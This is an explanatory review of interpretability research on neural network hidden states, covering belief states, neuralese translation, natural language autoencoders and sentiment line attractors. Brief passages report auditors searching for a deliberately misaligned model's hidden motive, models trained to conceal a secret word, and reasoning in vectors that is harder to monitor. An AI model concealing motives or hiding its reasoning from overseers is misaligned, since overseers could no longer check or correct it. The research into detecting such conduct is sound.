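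Beliefs can pass such tests, as the ridge probe shows. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on sequences produced by two interacting agents. When they replaced the activations that encoded one agent's belief with those from another sequence, the transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those implied by the new belief. This kind of edit did not work well for some other processes.

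### Learning a coin's bias

A belief can also be about a quantity that is fixed but unknown. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained LSTMs on 14 families of tasks, each with a known best strategy. In one family, every 20-step episode used a coin with a new, randomly chosen bias, and the network had to predict each toss. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the correct probability of heads is (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). After heads, tails, heads, it is 3/5. The best predictor needs to remember only these two counts.

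The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the best strategy. To compare the states, Mikulik and colleagues joined each LSTM's cell state and output state and reduced them to their main directions of variation. They then trained one small network to translate these states into the ideal predictor's states, and another to do the reverse. They checked whether the translated states matched the actual ones and led to the same outputs.

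Translation from the LSTM to the ideal predictor worked well on both measures, but the outputs often differed when translating in the other direction. The researchers suspect that the LSTM keeps distinctions the task doesn't need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the ideal predictor has one state for both. The LSTM may have two, and the ideal predictor's single state doesn't contain the information needed to choose between them.

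Untrained LSTMs often matched the ideal states about as well as trained ones, probably because a large random network sends nearly every history to its own vector, and a flexible translator can recover the counts from that vector. The test therefore has to include the network's outputs. Riechers and colleagues allowed only an affine map, which probably explains why their untrained networks did so much worse.

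The task's rewards also affect which beliefs a network keeps. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts and Bolland (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions when they could observe only part of their surroundings. During training, the hidden states gained information about beliefs relevant to choosing actions and lost information about the others.

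### What an edit can safely remove

If a network carries distinctions it doesn't need, one could in principle erase them without changing its behaviour. Zhang and Xu worked out how much. Let π(h) be the predictive equivalence class of hidden state h, and let Q be an edit that never changes it, so that

π(Q(h)) = π(h)

Suppose the hidden state has d units, and the network's predictions can vary in k independent ways near a state h. If Q leaves h in place, it can flatten at most d − k independent directions around h, because flattening one more would merge states that give different predictions. If a GRU trained on Mess3 used only the belief, k would be 2, because three probabilities that sum to 1 have two free values. With four layers of 64 units, an edit could then flatten up to 254 of the 256 directions, and the remaining two need not line up with any unit.

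Their hand-built state has one memory coordinate and two noise coordinates, so d = 3 and k = 1, and a safe edit can at most remove the noise. The harmful edit multiplied all three coordinates by 0.78, which would leave about 8% of the stored value after ten applications.

According to a related theorem, if there are finitely many meanings, a network can place their vectors far enough apart that a slightly disturbed vector is still closest to its original position. Moving each disturbed vector to the nearest valid position then restores the meaning exactly. Zhang and Xu tried this on an eight-state automaton, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.23 at every step. The error was 0.670 without correction, 0.254 for a recurrent network trained with noise, and 0.187 with the correction. Some error remained, presumably because the noise was sometimes large enough to push a vector closer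 to the wrong state.

This can't work for a continuous range of meanings. To remain recoverable after any disturbance up to size ε, each meaning would need its own ball of radius ε, and a finite-dimensional space doesn't have room for that many separate balls. A GRU's hidden state stays within fixed bounds, so it has room for only finitely many, which is too few even for the infinitely many beliefs that Mess3 can reach. Zhang and Xu also tested a state that combined one of four modes with a continuous value. They could restore the mode exactly, but also rounding the continuous value raised that value's error from 0.118 to 0.129.

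New evidence can reduce errors that no internal edit can. In the boiler model, suppose noise shifts the belief that the residents are home from 0.74 to 0.5. If the boiler then runs, the correct belief becomes 0.835 and the disturbed one 0.74, so the gap shrinks from 0.24 to about 0.1. More generally, Zhang and Xu estimate that if each step adds an error of b, and an observation every H steps multiplies the accumulated error by κ < 1, the error stays below roughly Hb/(1 − κ). With b = 0.01, H = 5 and κ = 0.5, this limit is 0.1.

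### When nobody built the process

The main limit of all these experiments is that researchers know the correct belief only because they built the process. Nobody has the matrices T⁽ˣ⁾ for English, so nobody can calculate what a language model's belief should be after half a sentence. Even with a perfect model of the data, researchers could not tell from it what caused the data. The boiler log would look the same if "home" and "away" were instead "cold weather" and "warm weather", and the 0.74 would then be the probability of a cold day.

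Work on large language models in 2026 has only partly removed the need for a known process. Balcells and colleagues gave six open models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models and decoded the beliefs with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99, but they too had chosen the processes. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief-like shapes in a pretrained model without a known process, but prediction and intervention both supported that interpretation in only one group of features.

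## Agents that exchange vectors: meaning as what a vector tells a listener

When one network sends a vector to another, researchers can define the vector's meaning as what the listener can conclude from it about the sender's situation. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) used this definition to translate vectors from the language they called "neuralese" into short English phrases.

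In one of their games, two cars that cannot see each other must reach their goals without colliding. A recurrent network controls each car. At every step it receives an observation, its memory from the previous step (a GRU state of 256 numbers) and the other car's latest message (a vector of 64 numbers). From these it computes a value for each possible action, a new memory and a new message. Training rewards only success in the game, so nobody decides what the messages should mean.

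### Belief or action

Andreas and colleagues contrast two definitions of a message's meaning. Here x_a is the speaker's observation, z is the message, x_b is the listener's observation and u_b is the listener's action.

- The semantic definition is the belief the message induces about the speaker's situation, p(x_a | z, x_b).
- The pragmatic definition is the behaviour it induces in the listener, p(u_b | z, x_b).

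Their example uses two languages for three shapes. One language has a word for each shape, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The speaker names a shape, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. To fill in the details, suppose the shapes are a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon, all equally likely.

| Message | Listener's belief | Best lever |
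|---|---|---|
| "hexagon" | hexagon 1 | large |
| "few" | triangle 1 | large |
| "many" | hexagon ½, octagon ½ | either, with a ½ chance of being right |

Under the semantic definition, "hexagon" translates as "many", because "few" would rule out the hexagon. Under the pragmatic definition, it translates as "few", which leads the listener to pull the correct lever but believe something false.

The researchers chose the semantic definition because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. It is also better for interpretation because pragmatic meaning depends heavily on the task. In the lever game, "hexagon" and "triangle" have the same pragmatic meaning, but their pragmatic meanings would differ if the levers stood for the number of sides.

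### Matching beliefs

The belief follows from Bayes' rule:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ_x′ p(z | x′) p(x′, x_b)

The sum runs over every situation x′ the speaker might be in. To compare a vector z with a phrase z′, Andreas and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two beliefs are identical and grows as they differ:

D_KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ_x β(x) log(β(x) / β′(x))

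q(z, z′) = E[D_KL(β(z, X_b) ‖ β(z′, X_b))]

The average E covers situations in which a speaker might send either message. The translation of z is the phrase with the lowest q.

A conventional translation system would instead choose the phrase people use most often in the situations where the agent sends z. Suppose, for example, that the other car is equally likely to be in the intersection or elsewhere, and that people playing the game usually type "ok" wherever they are.

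| Message | Probability of sending it in the intersection | Probability elsewhere | Belief that the speaker is in the intersection | How often people use it when the agent sends z | Divergence from z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector z | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | | 0 |
| "ok" | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.725 | 0.50 |
| "crossing" | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.275 | 0.008 |

The conventional system picks "ok", which is common but almost uninformative. The belief criterion picks "crossing".

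The real games have too many situations to sum over, so the researchers sampled them. They also trained a small network on human messages to estimate how likely people are to use each phrase in each situation.

### The limit on lost reward

Since "many" can lead the listener to the wrong lever, one might expect semantic translations to harm cooperation. Andreas and colleagues prove a limit on the harm for a simple game with one message, one action and a reward between 0 and 1. If the listener always takes the best action given its belief, and q is at most D, then

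expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward in a shared language − √(2D)

The proof uses δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the original and translated beliefs give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, δ averages at most √(D/2). Replacing one belief with the other changes the expected reward of any fixed action by at most δ. So the expected reward of the action that was best under the original belief is at most δ lower under the translated one. The listener picks an action whose expected reward under the translated belief is at least that high, and switching back to the original belief lowers this action's expected reward by at most another δ. The total loss is at most 2δ, which averages at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

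The guarantee is weak unless the translation is very close. For "crossing", D is 0.008 and the listener loses at most 0.13. For "ok", D is 0.50 and the listener could lose the entire reward of 1. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives D = log 2 = 0.69, so the theorem doesn't limit the loss there either. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires D to be 0.005 or less.

### Colours, birds and cars

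Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. In two of them, both players see a pair of colours or a pair of bird photographs, and the speaker has to indicate one. The third is the driving game, which pairs of paid workers played 382 times using messages of one to three words.

Translations are scored by how well a listener can use them to guess which of two possible situations the speaker was in, with random guessing scoring 0.5. For translations into English, the listener was a "model human", a simple regression model trained on human messages. The researchers report that it matched real people's judgements 83% of the time for colours and 77% for both birds and driving. These figures equal its scores in the game on messages from real people, so they may show how often it identified the situation a person had described, rather than how often it agreed with another human listener.

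The scores for the driving game are in the paper, and Andreas and colleagues also show those for colours and birds in their slides.

| Game | Translation | Random phrase or vector | Direct (most frequent) | Belief matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | agent to English | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Colours | English to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Birds | agent to English | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
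| Birds | English to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Driving | agent to English | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Driving | English to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Belief matching performs best in every comparison. For colours, the model human did slightly better with translated vectors (0.86) than with people's own messages (0.83). The researchers suggest that the agents described colours more effectively than the people in the dataset did.

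The results for the driving task are much weaker. Direct translation did worse than chance in both directions, and belief matching beat chance by only 0.07 and 0.11. Two agents using their own vectors scored 0.85, so the translations lost most of the information. In a second test, an agent drove alongside a replayed human game. Both players completed the task in 67% of games with belief matching, 67% with direct translation and 64% with random translation. Because random messages worked almost as well as translated ones, these completion rates are little evidence of what the messages mean.

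### From a message to the whole state

A message is a small part of what the agents carry from one step to the next. Each of the two agents has a memory of 256 numbers and a message of 64, so a single message is a tenth of the total. The agent computes its message from its memory and its current observation, but the researchers estimated p(z | x_a) with a separate network that had no access to the memory. Their translations therefore describe only the speaker's present situation. If a message also indicated that the other car had given way three steps earlier, the translation would leave that out.

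Andreas and colleagues propose extending the method to encoder-decoder networks, in which one network turns an input into a vector and another produces an output from it. The encoder acts as the speaker and the decoder as the listener. If the decoder receives only the encoder's final hidden state, as when Cho and colleagues computed a phrase's representation, the message is the encoder's whole state at that point.

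In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) studied a network of this kind. Its encoder, a GRU, reads a scene of up to 20 objects, some of them marked as targets, and produces a vector of 64 numbers. The decoder receives this vector and the features of one object at a time, and predicts whether that object is a target. The network learned from randomly generated scenes, without any language, and became almost perfectly accurate.

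In this study, the meaning of a vector is the set of objects it picks out in any scene. A single scene isn't enough to determine this because different meanings can pick out the same object. If the target is a red triangle and the scene contains no other red objects or triangles, "red" and "triangle" both pick out the target. The researchers therefore kept the vector fixed, gave the decoder other scenes, and recorded its decisions in a table. They made a similar table for the phrase a person had used in the original scene and compared the two.

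This comes close to predictive equivalence. The decoder sees one object at a time, so a vector can affect its output only by determining which kinds of object the decoder accepts. Two vectors are equivalent if they lead to the same decision for every possible object, and the tables report a check of this on a sample.

| Proposed meaning | Agreement on single objects | On whole scenes | On full tables |
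|---|---|---|---|
| Random decisions | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Only objects identical to an original target | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| What a human phrase picks out | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The human phrase is clearly the best of these readings, although about two thirds of the vectors differ from it somewhere in their tables.

Andreas and Klein then tested whether logical operations act as linear maps on the vectors. For negation, they found pairs of vectors f and f′ whose tables matched a phrase and its opposite, such as "red" and "not red", and fitted one matrix N so that Nf ≈ f′. When they applied N to new vectors and decoded the results, the decoder's decisions matched the negated phrase for 97% of objects and 45% of full tables. For "and" and "or", they fitted a separate matrix M for each so that Mf + Mf′ ≈ f″, where f″ is the vector for the combined phrase. The decisions matched the combined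 phrase for 90% of objects and 37% of full tables with "and", and for 92% of objects and 19% of full tables with "or".

These edits are good evidence because the researchers predicted the decoder's behaviour from the meaning and then checked the prediction. The result for "and" is less striking than it looks, since a rule that accepts only copies of the original targets already agrees with 81% of the decisions. The test also used only vectors whose tables exactly matched a known logical phrase, so it does not show how negation would act on other vectors.

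### Language models that describe vectors

The 2017 dictionary could only choose from a list of common phrases, but more recent methods train a language model to write about a vector in its own words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models to answer questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?" about activations inserted into their input. They tested the method on Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. In one test, the Gemma oracle was applied to models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

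Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did without questions and labelled answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text description. The second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ, and the researchers measure success by

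variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect recovery. They reached 0.6 to 0.8 on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

None of these studies read an RNN's recurrent state. An autoencoder of this kind usually describes the residual stream at one layer and one token, while the model's attention layers can also draw on earlier tokens. Even a perfect description would therefore cover only part of what the model can use.

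The reconstructor acts as the listener, but it has to recover the vector, whereas the 2017 listener had to work out the speaker's situation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this is a serious weakness, because a description can identify a vector without being true of it. If the verbalizer wrote "Paris" for every vector about Rome and "Rome" for every vector about Paris, the reconstructor could learn the code and recover both perfectly. These descriptions would fail the belief criterion, because an English-speaking listener would think of the wrong city.

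An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports the argument. An autoencoder whose training began with deliberately implausible descriptions explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a standard one. Yet a judge model found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard autoencoder.

Reconstruction can also fail to reward useful information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give the example of a vector that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows this to "left or right" is informative, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four. The reconstructor's best single guess therefore doesn't improve, and the verbalizer earns no extra reward. Divergence between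 beliefs would reflect the improvement, because it compares entire distributions. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to model the distribution of vectors that fit a description. It kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of false claims.

### Checks and inventions

A good reconstruction doesn't prove a description true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions and looked for changes in the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its activation mentioned "rabbit" as a likely ending. They rewrote the description to mention a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But replacing the activation with the one reconstructed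 from the edited description had no effect.

The edit might have just made the word "mouse" more likely, so the researchers also tried an edit that did not name the desired output. They gave the model a prompt that asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description led to more odd answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the result would be the same if it had captured a stored instruction or a tendency towards certain outputs. That seems right, but the experiment still shows that the edited content affected the model's choice.

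Descriptions can also be useful in practice. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a test in which AI auditors tried to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Without access to the model's training data, they succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% with other tools.

The descriptions contain many invented details, which researchers call confabulations. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more reliable about themes than about names and quotations, so they advise reading descriptions for themes. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens.

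Lek and colleagues checked four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model read. Yet a judge who saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One example suggests how both can be true. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and a description of the activation offered "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both names are wrong, but their endings resemble the right one, which might be enough for a reconstructor to rebuild the activation. Some unsupported claims may also correctly describe what the model expects to come next, so the share of unsupported claims is not a simple error rate.

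Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues reran this on three open models, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims on Qwen3-8B by having a judge model reward true statements and penalise false ones during a short final phase of training. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

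A description may also draw on the verbalizer's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested earlier methods with questions such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations answered 64% correctly on average, and so did the ordinary model when it read the text. However, Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging a book's period, a blogger's age or a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. It is still unclear where the answers came from, because the verbalizer might have recovered part of the text from the activation and made the inference itself.

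### What "neuralese" means now

In 2026, "neuralese" usually refers to a model's own reasoning in vectors. Most reasoning models write intermediate steps as text and read them back. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes the alternative, "neuralese recurrence", as sending the vector from the last layer back to the first, much as looped transformers do. An early example was Coconut, released in December 2024. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that on one logic test Coconut matched a model that reasoned in text, at 98.8% accuracy, while using about a tenth as many tokens.

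The term "neuralese" became prominent in September 2026, after a report that OpenAI's Astra had a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The 2017 dictionary would be hard to apply to such reasoning because it relied on records of what people said in the same situations as the agents, and no such records exist for the intermediate steps of a network's reasoning.

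## Sentiment classifiers: a position along a line, or a single unit

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text, such as a product review, is favourable or unfavourable. Researchers have found a single unit that tracked sentiment in one network that does this, while in others sentiment was the position of the whole hidden state along a line.

### One unit in 4,096

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model, an LSTM variant with one layer of 4,096 units, read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and learned to predict the next byte. It received no star ratings or sentiment labels.

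Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the labels of reviews from the model's final cell state. They used an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the classifier's weights and so pushes most of them to zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a blog post on the same work, reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, which led the researchers to one that was highly predictive on its own. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, a simple threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units. The researchers took this to mean that the single unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment.

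Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the model generated text, and published five random samples for each setting. With the unit at +1, the model wrote lines like "Best hammock ever!" With the unit at −1, it mostly wrote complaints, though one sample opens with "Great little item". They suggest that this reflects the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Ten samples are too few to measure the effect, and they did not compare the results with those from fixing other units, but the experiment does show that the unit affects what the model writes.

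An LSTM's gates act on each coordinate separately. The researchers guess that this encourages the network to align features with single units, which would explain why sentiment ends up in one unit.

### What the other units carry

Donnelly and Roegiest (2025), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked how much information about sentiment the other 4,095 units carry. They trained classifiers on all of the original model's units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent on four sets of reviews.

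| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

IMDB is the dataset most favourable to the single unit. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences, a classifier restricted to that unit makes about 40% more errors than one that uses all the units. Removing the unit makes almost no difference on any of the datasets. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of them beat the sentiment unit. The comparison is uneven because each classifier had 100 units instead of one, but the result still contradicts the idea that almost all the information is in one unit.

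Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs, but the network itself went on using it, so their result does not show that the network can do without the unit. The unit's value feeds into the other units at every step, and some of their information about sentiment may have come from it. A better test would hold the unit at a neutral value while the network reads a review, then check whether a classifier can still identify the review's sentiment from the other units. Neither paper reports this test.

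The label "sentiment of the review" is also too broad, because the final state depends heavily on the last few words. This fits the original description of the unit as an estimate of local sentiment. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Averaging the cell state over the whole text avoided the problem but somewhat reduced accuracy on short reviews.

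### Fixed points and time constants

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) analysed the hidden state as a whole in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They argued that most units have no clear interpretation, and that the few interpretable ones may not be important. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, update gate RNNs (a simpler gated design) and traditional ungated RNNs on labelled reviews from Yelp, IMDB and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

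The researchers first collected the hidden states that each network passed through on 1,000 test reviews, and looked for the directions in which these states varied most, called principal components. Two or three components accounted for about 90% of the variance in the LSTM trained on Yelp, while the states of an untrained LSTM spread over many more directions.

Then they looked for fixed points. A fixed point is a state that the network leaves unchanged when it receives no input:

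h* = F(h*, 0)

The 0 stands for an input vector of zeros, which is close to the average of all the word vectors. To find such points, they started from states the network had actually visited and adjusted h to make

q = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

as small as possible, where N is the number of units. They accepted points with q below 10⁻⁸, which means that a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per step. Even if it drifted the same way throughout a 175-word review, it would move by less than 0.02. They found about 500 such points for each architecture, and the points lay along a slightly curved line.

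What happens near a fixed point depends on how the network responds to a small push. Close to h*, a linear equation approximates the update:

Δh_t = J_rec Δh_{t-1} + J_inp x_t

Here Δh is the displacement from the fixed point, and J_rec and J_inp are Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old state and the input, respectively. In general, J_rec changes the direction of a displacement. Along its eigenvectors, however, it only multiplies the displacement by a number, the eigenvalue λ, so after k steps with no further input the displacement has been multiplied by λᵏ. It halves at each step if λ is 0.5, stays the same if λ is 1, and grows if λ is above 1.

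The time constant converts an eigenvalue into a length of memory:

τ = |1 / ln|λ||

τ is the number of steps after which about 37% of a push remains. For λ = 0.999, ln λ is about −0.0010005, so τ is about 1,000 tokens.

| Eigenvalue | Time constant in tokens | Share of a push left after 175 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 84% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | practically none |

The average Yelp review has about 175 words. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens, the next two had time constants of around 100, and the rest faded faster. So only a few directions can carry information from the start of a review to its end.

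Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found that the slowest direction runs along the line of fixed points. This arrangement, called a line attractor, works like a level gutter with a marble in it. If you push the marble up the side, it rolls back down, but if you push it along the gutter, it stays where you left it.

### The evidence so far

Positive words pushed the state one way along the line, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. The line was also nearly parallel to the readout weights, so a state further along it gave a more confident prediction. The state therefore represents the evidence so far, roughly a running total of positive words minus negative ones.

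For example, suppose a network has two units and its J_rec has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). The eigenvalues of J_rec are 1 along (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1). Let "delicious" add (0.4, 0) to the state, "mediocre" add (0, −0.2), and other words add nothing.

| Word read | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Average, the position along the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.2 |
| food | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.2 |
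| but | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.2 |
| mediocre | 0.225 | −0.025 | 0.1 |
| service | 0.163 | 0.038 | 0.1 |

Unit 2 doesn't change when the network reads "delicious", and then rises on "food" and "but", so it would be hard to label from its values. The average of the two units changes only at opinion words.

In a real network J_rec is not symmetric, and a word's lasting effect takes two vectors to describe:

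lasting effect of word x ≈ r₁ (ℓ₁ᵀ J_inp x)

The left eigenvector ℓ₁ determines how much of the push the network retains, and the right eigenvector r₁ gives the direction in which the network stores it. In the example, ℓ₁ is (½, ½) and r₁ is (1, 1), so "delicious" has a lasting effect of 0.2 × (1, 1).

There is a good reason for a trained network to add up evidence like this. The readout gives the logarithm of the odds that the review is positive. If the words were independent of one another once the label is known, Bayes' rule would give

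log odds = log(prior odds) + Σ log(P(word | positive) / P(word | negative))

A word four times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones would add log 4, or about 1.39, wherever it appeared. On this scale, a position along the line is a belief about the label. The boiler model's update was more complicated because the residents could come and go, but a review's label stays the same throughout.

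Unlike a list of unit meanings, the linear equation for the line attractor predicts the next state from the present state and the next word, and one can compare that prediction with the real state. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a typical one-step error of about 10%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they measured the error relative to the length of the whole state vector. If a word usually changes the vector only a little, predicting no change at all would also give a small error, and they don't report that baseline. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original.

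The ungated networks were a partial exception. The one trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation. The gated designs were much more alike, which is relevant to whether hidden states in different networks can have the same meaning.

### "Not bad"

Running totals ignore word order, so a network that only added up evidence would do no better than a bag-of-words model, which gives every word a weight and sums the weights. The gated networks did better on Yelp, scoring between 95.05% and 95.84% against 93.37% for the bag of words, but all four kinds of network did worse than the bag of words on IMDB. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the Yelp networks had some way of handling phrases like "not bad", and said that their analysis had missed it. They had also concentrated on the slowest direction rather than the faster ones.

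Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied how a GRU trained on Yelp reviews processes context. Shuffling the words of each review lowered its accuracy by about 4%, close to that of a bag-of-words model. To find the words responsible for the difference, they looked for those that most changed J_inp, the network's response to the next word. Among the 10,000 most common words, they found "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with less obvious ones such as "two" and "poisoning".

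These modifiers push the state off the line rather than along it. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in where the state lands. There, the network responds differently to opinion words, so a positive word after "not" counts as less positive or even as negative. The state then returns to the line, with average time constants of 2.6 tokens in one direction and 4.3 in the other. At the slower rate, about 10% of the effect remains after ten tokens.

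To test this, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the modifier directions from the state at every step. The network still added up positive and negative words but stopped responding to "not" and "extremely", and its accuracy fell about as far as it had with shuffled text. Removing randomly chosen directions had a negligible effect. This is much stronger evidence than there was for the original line, because the intervention disabled one predicted ability and left another intact.

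It also shows that judging directions by their variance can be misleading. The top two principal components hold most of the variance but do not contain the modifier directions. Someone who kept only those two would conclude that the states after "The food was" and "The food was not" meant nearly the same thing. The two states may lie at nearly the same position along the line, but they are not predictively equivalent, because the word "good" will move them differently.

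Two smaller effects give extra weight to the first and last words of a review. The network's initial state lies off the line, in the same region as the intensifiers, so it amplifies the first words. Each opinion word also has a temporary effect that fades over about 50 tokens, so the last words are still having this effect when the review ends. Removing the first effect reduced the number of correctly classified test reviews by 68, and letting the second fade before the readout reduced it by 20.

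Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then built these findings into the bag-of-words model, adding modifiers with decaying effects and special treatment for the beginning and end of each review. Its accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU. The researchers used their reading of the hidden state to build a separate, simpler model that does nearly the same job, which is a better check than most such readings get.

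### More than two labels

A line is enough for two exclusive labels, but more labels can require more dimensions. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis on other tasks in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*. With three news topics, the states filled a triangle, with one topic at each corner. With four, they filled a tetrahedron. In general, N exclusive labels needed N − 1 dimensions, because adding the same amount to every label's score does not change the prediction. When a text could have either, both or neither of two labels, the states formed a square.

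Networks trained on ratings from one to five stars used a plane rather than a line. One direction roughly tracked how positive the words were, and the other how intense they were. "Okay" therefore counted as evidence for three stars, and several uses of "poor" did not have the same effect as one "horrible". Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes from a table of how often each word appears under each label. They also found that stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, could reduce the number of dimensions the networks used.

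The N − 1 rule does not always hold. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained small networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven kinds, such as adding a song to a playlist. The rule predicts six dimensions, but four were enough to capture 95% of the variance, the usual measure, in a GRU and an ungated RNN with 20 units, and five were enough in an LSTM. Fewer dimensions can suffice because a classifier only has to give the correct label the highest score. Seven labels could even share a plane, with their readout vectors spread around a circle. The fixed points also varied with the type and size of network, and included saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others.

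### Curved and moving states

Fixed points describe where a state settles, but some networks do much of their computation before then. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) trained a network on a task from neuroscience. The network received two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one mattered, and had to report whether that signal was positive or negative. They measured how far the state moved when either signal changed slightly. The state was about equally sensitive to both signals early on, but barely responded to the irrelevant one by the time of the answer. A single map from states to meanings would not capture this change, because differences between states reflect both signals at the start and mainly the relevant one at the end.

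In a second task, the network had to remember two angles and repeat them in order after a delay. Angles are circular, so the states for all possible pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A flat plane can't hold a torus without giving some different pairs the same point. The torus was also unevenly curved, and it changed shape during recall. While the network reported one angle, it compressed the differences that encoded the other. Pellegrino and Chadwick used small tasks with known inputs, and nobody has as complete a description of all possible English reviews.

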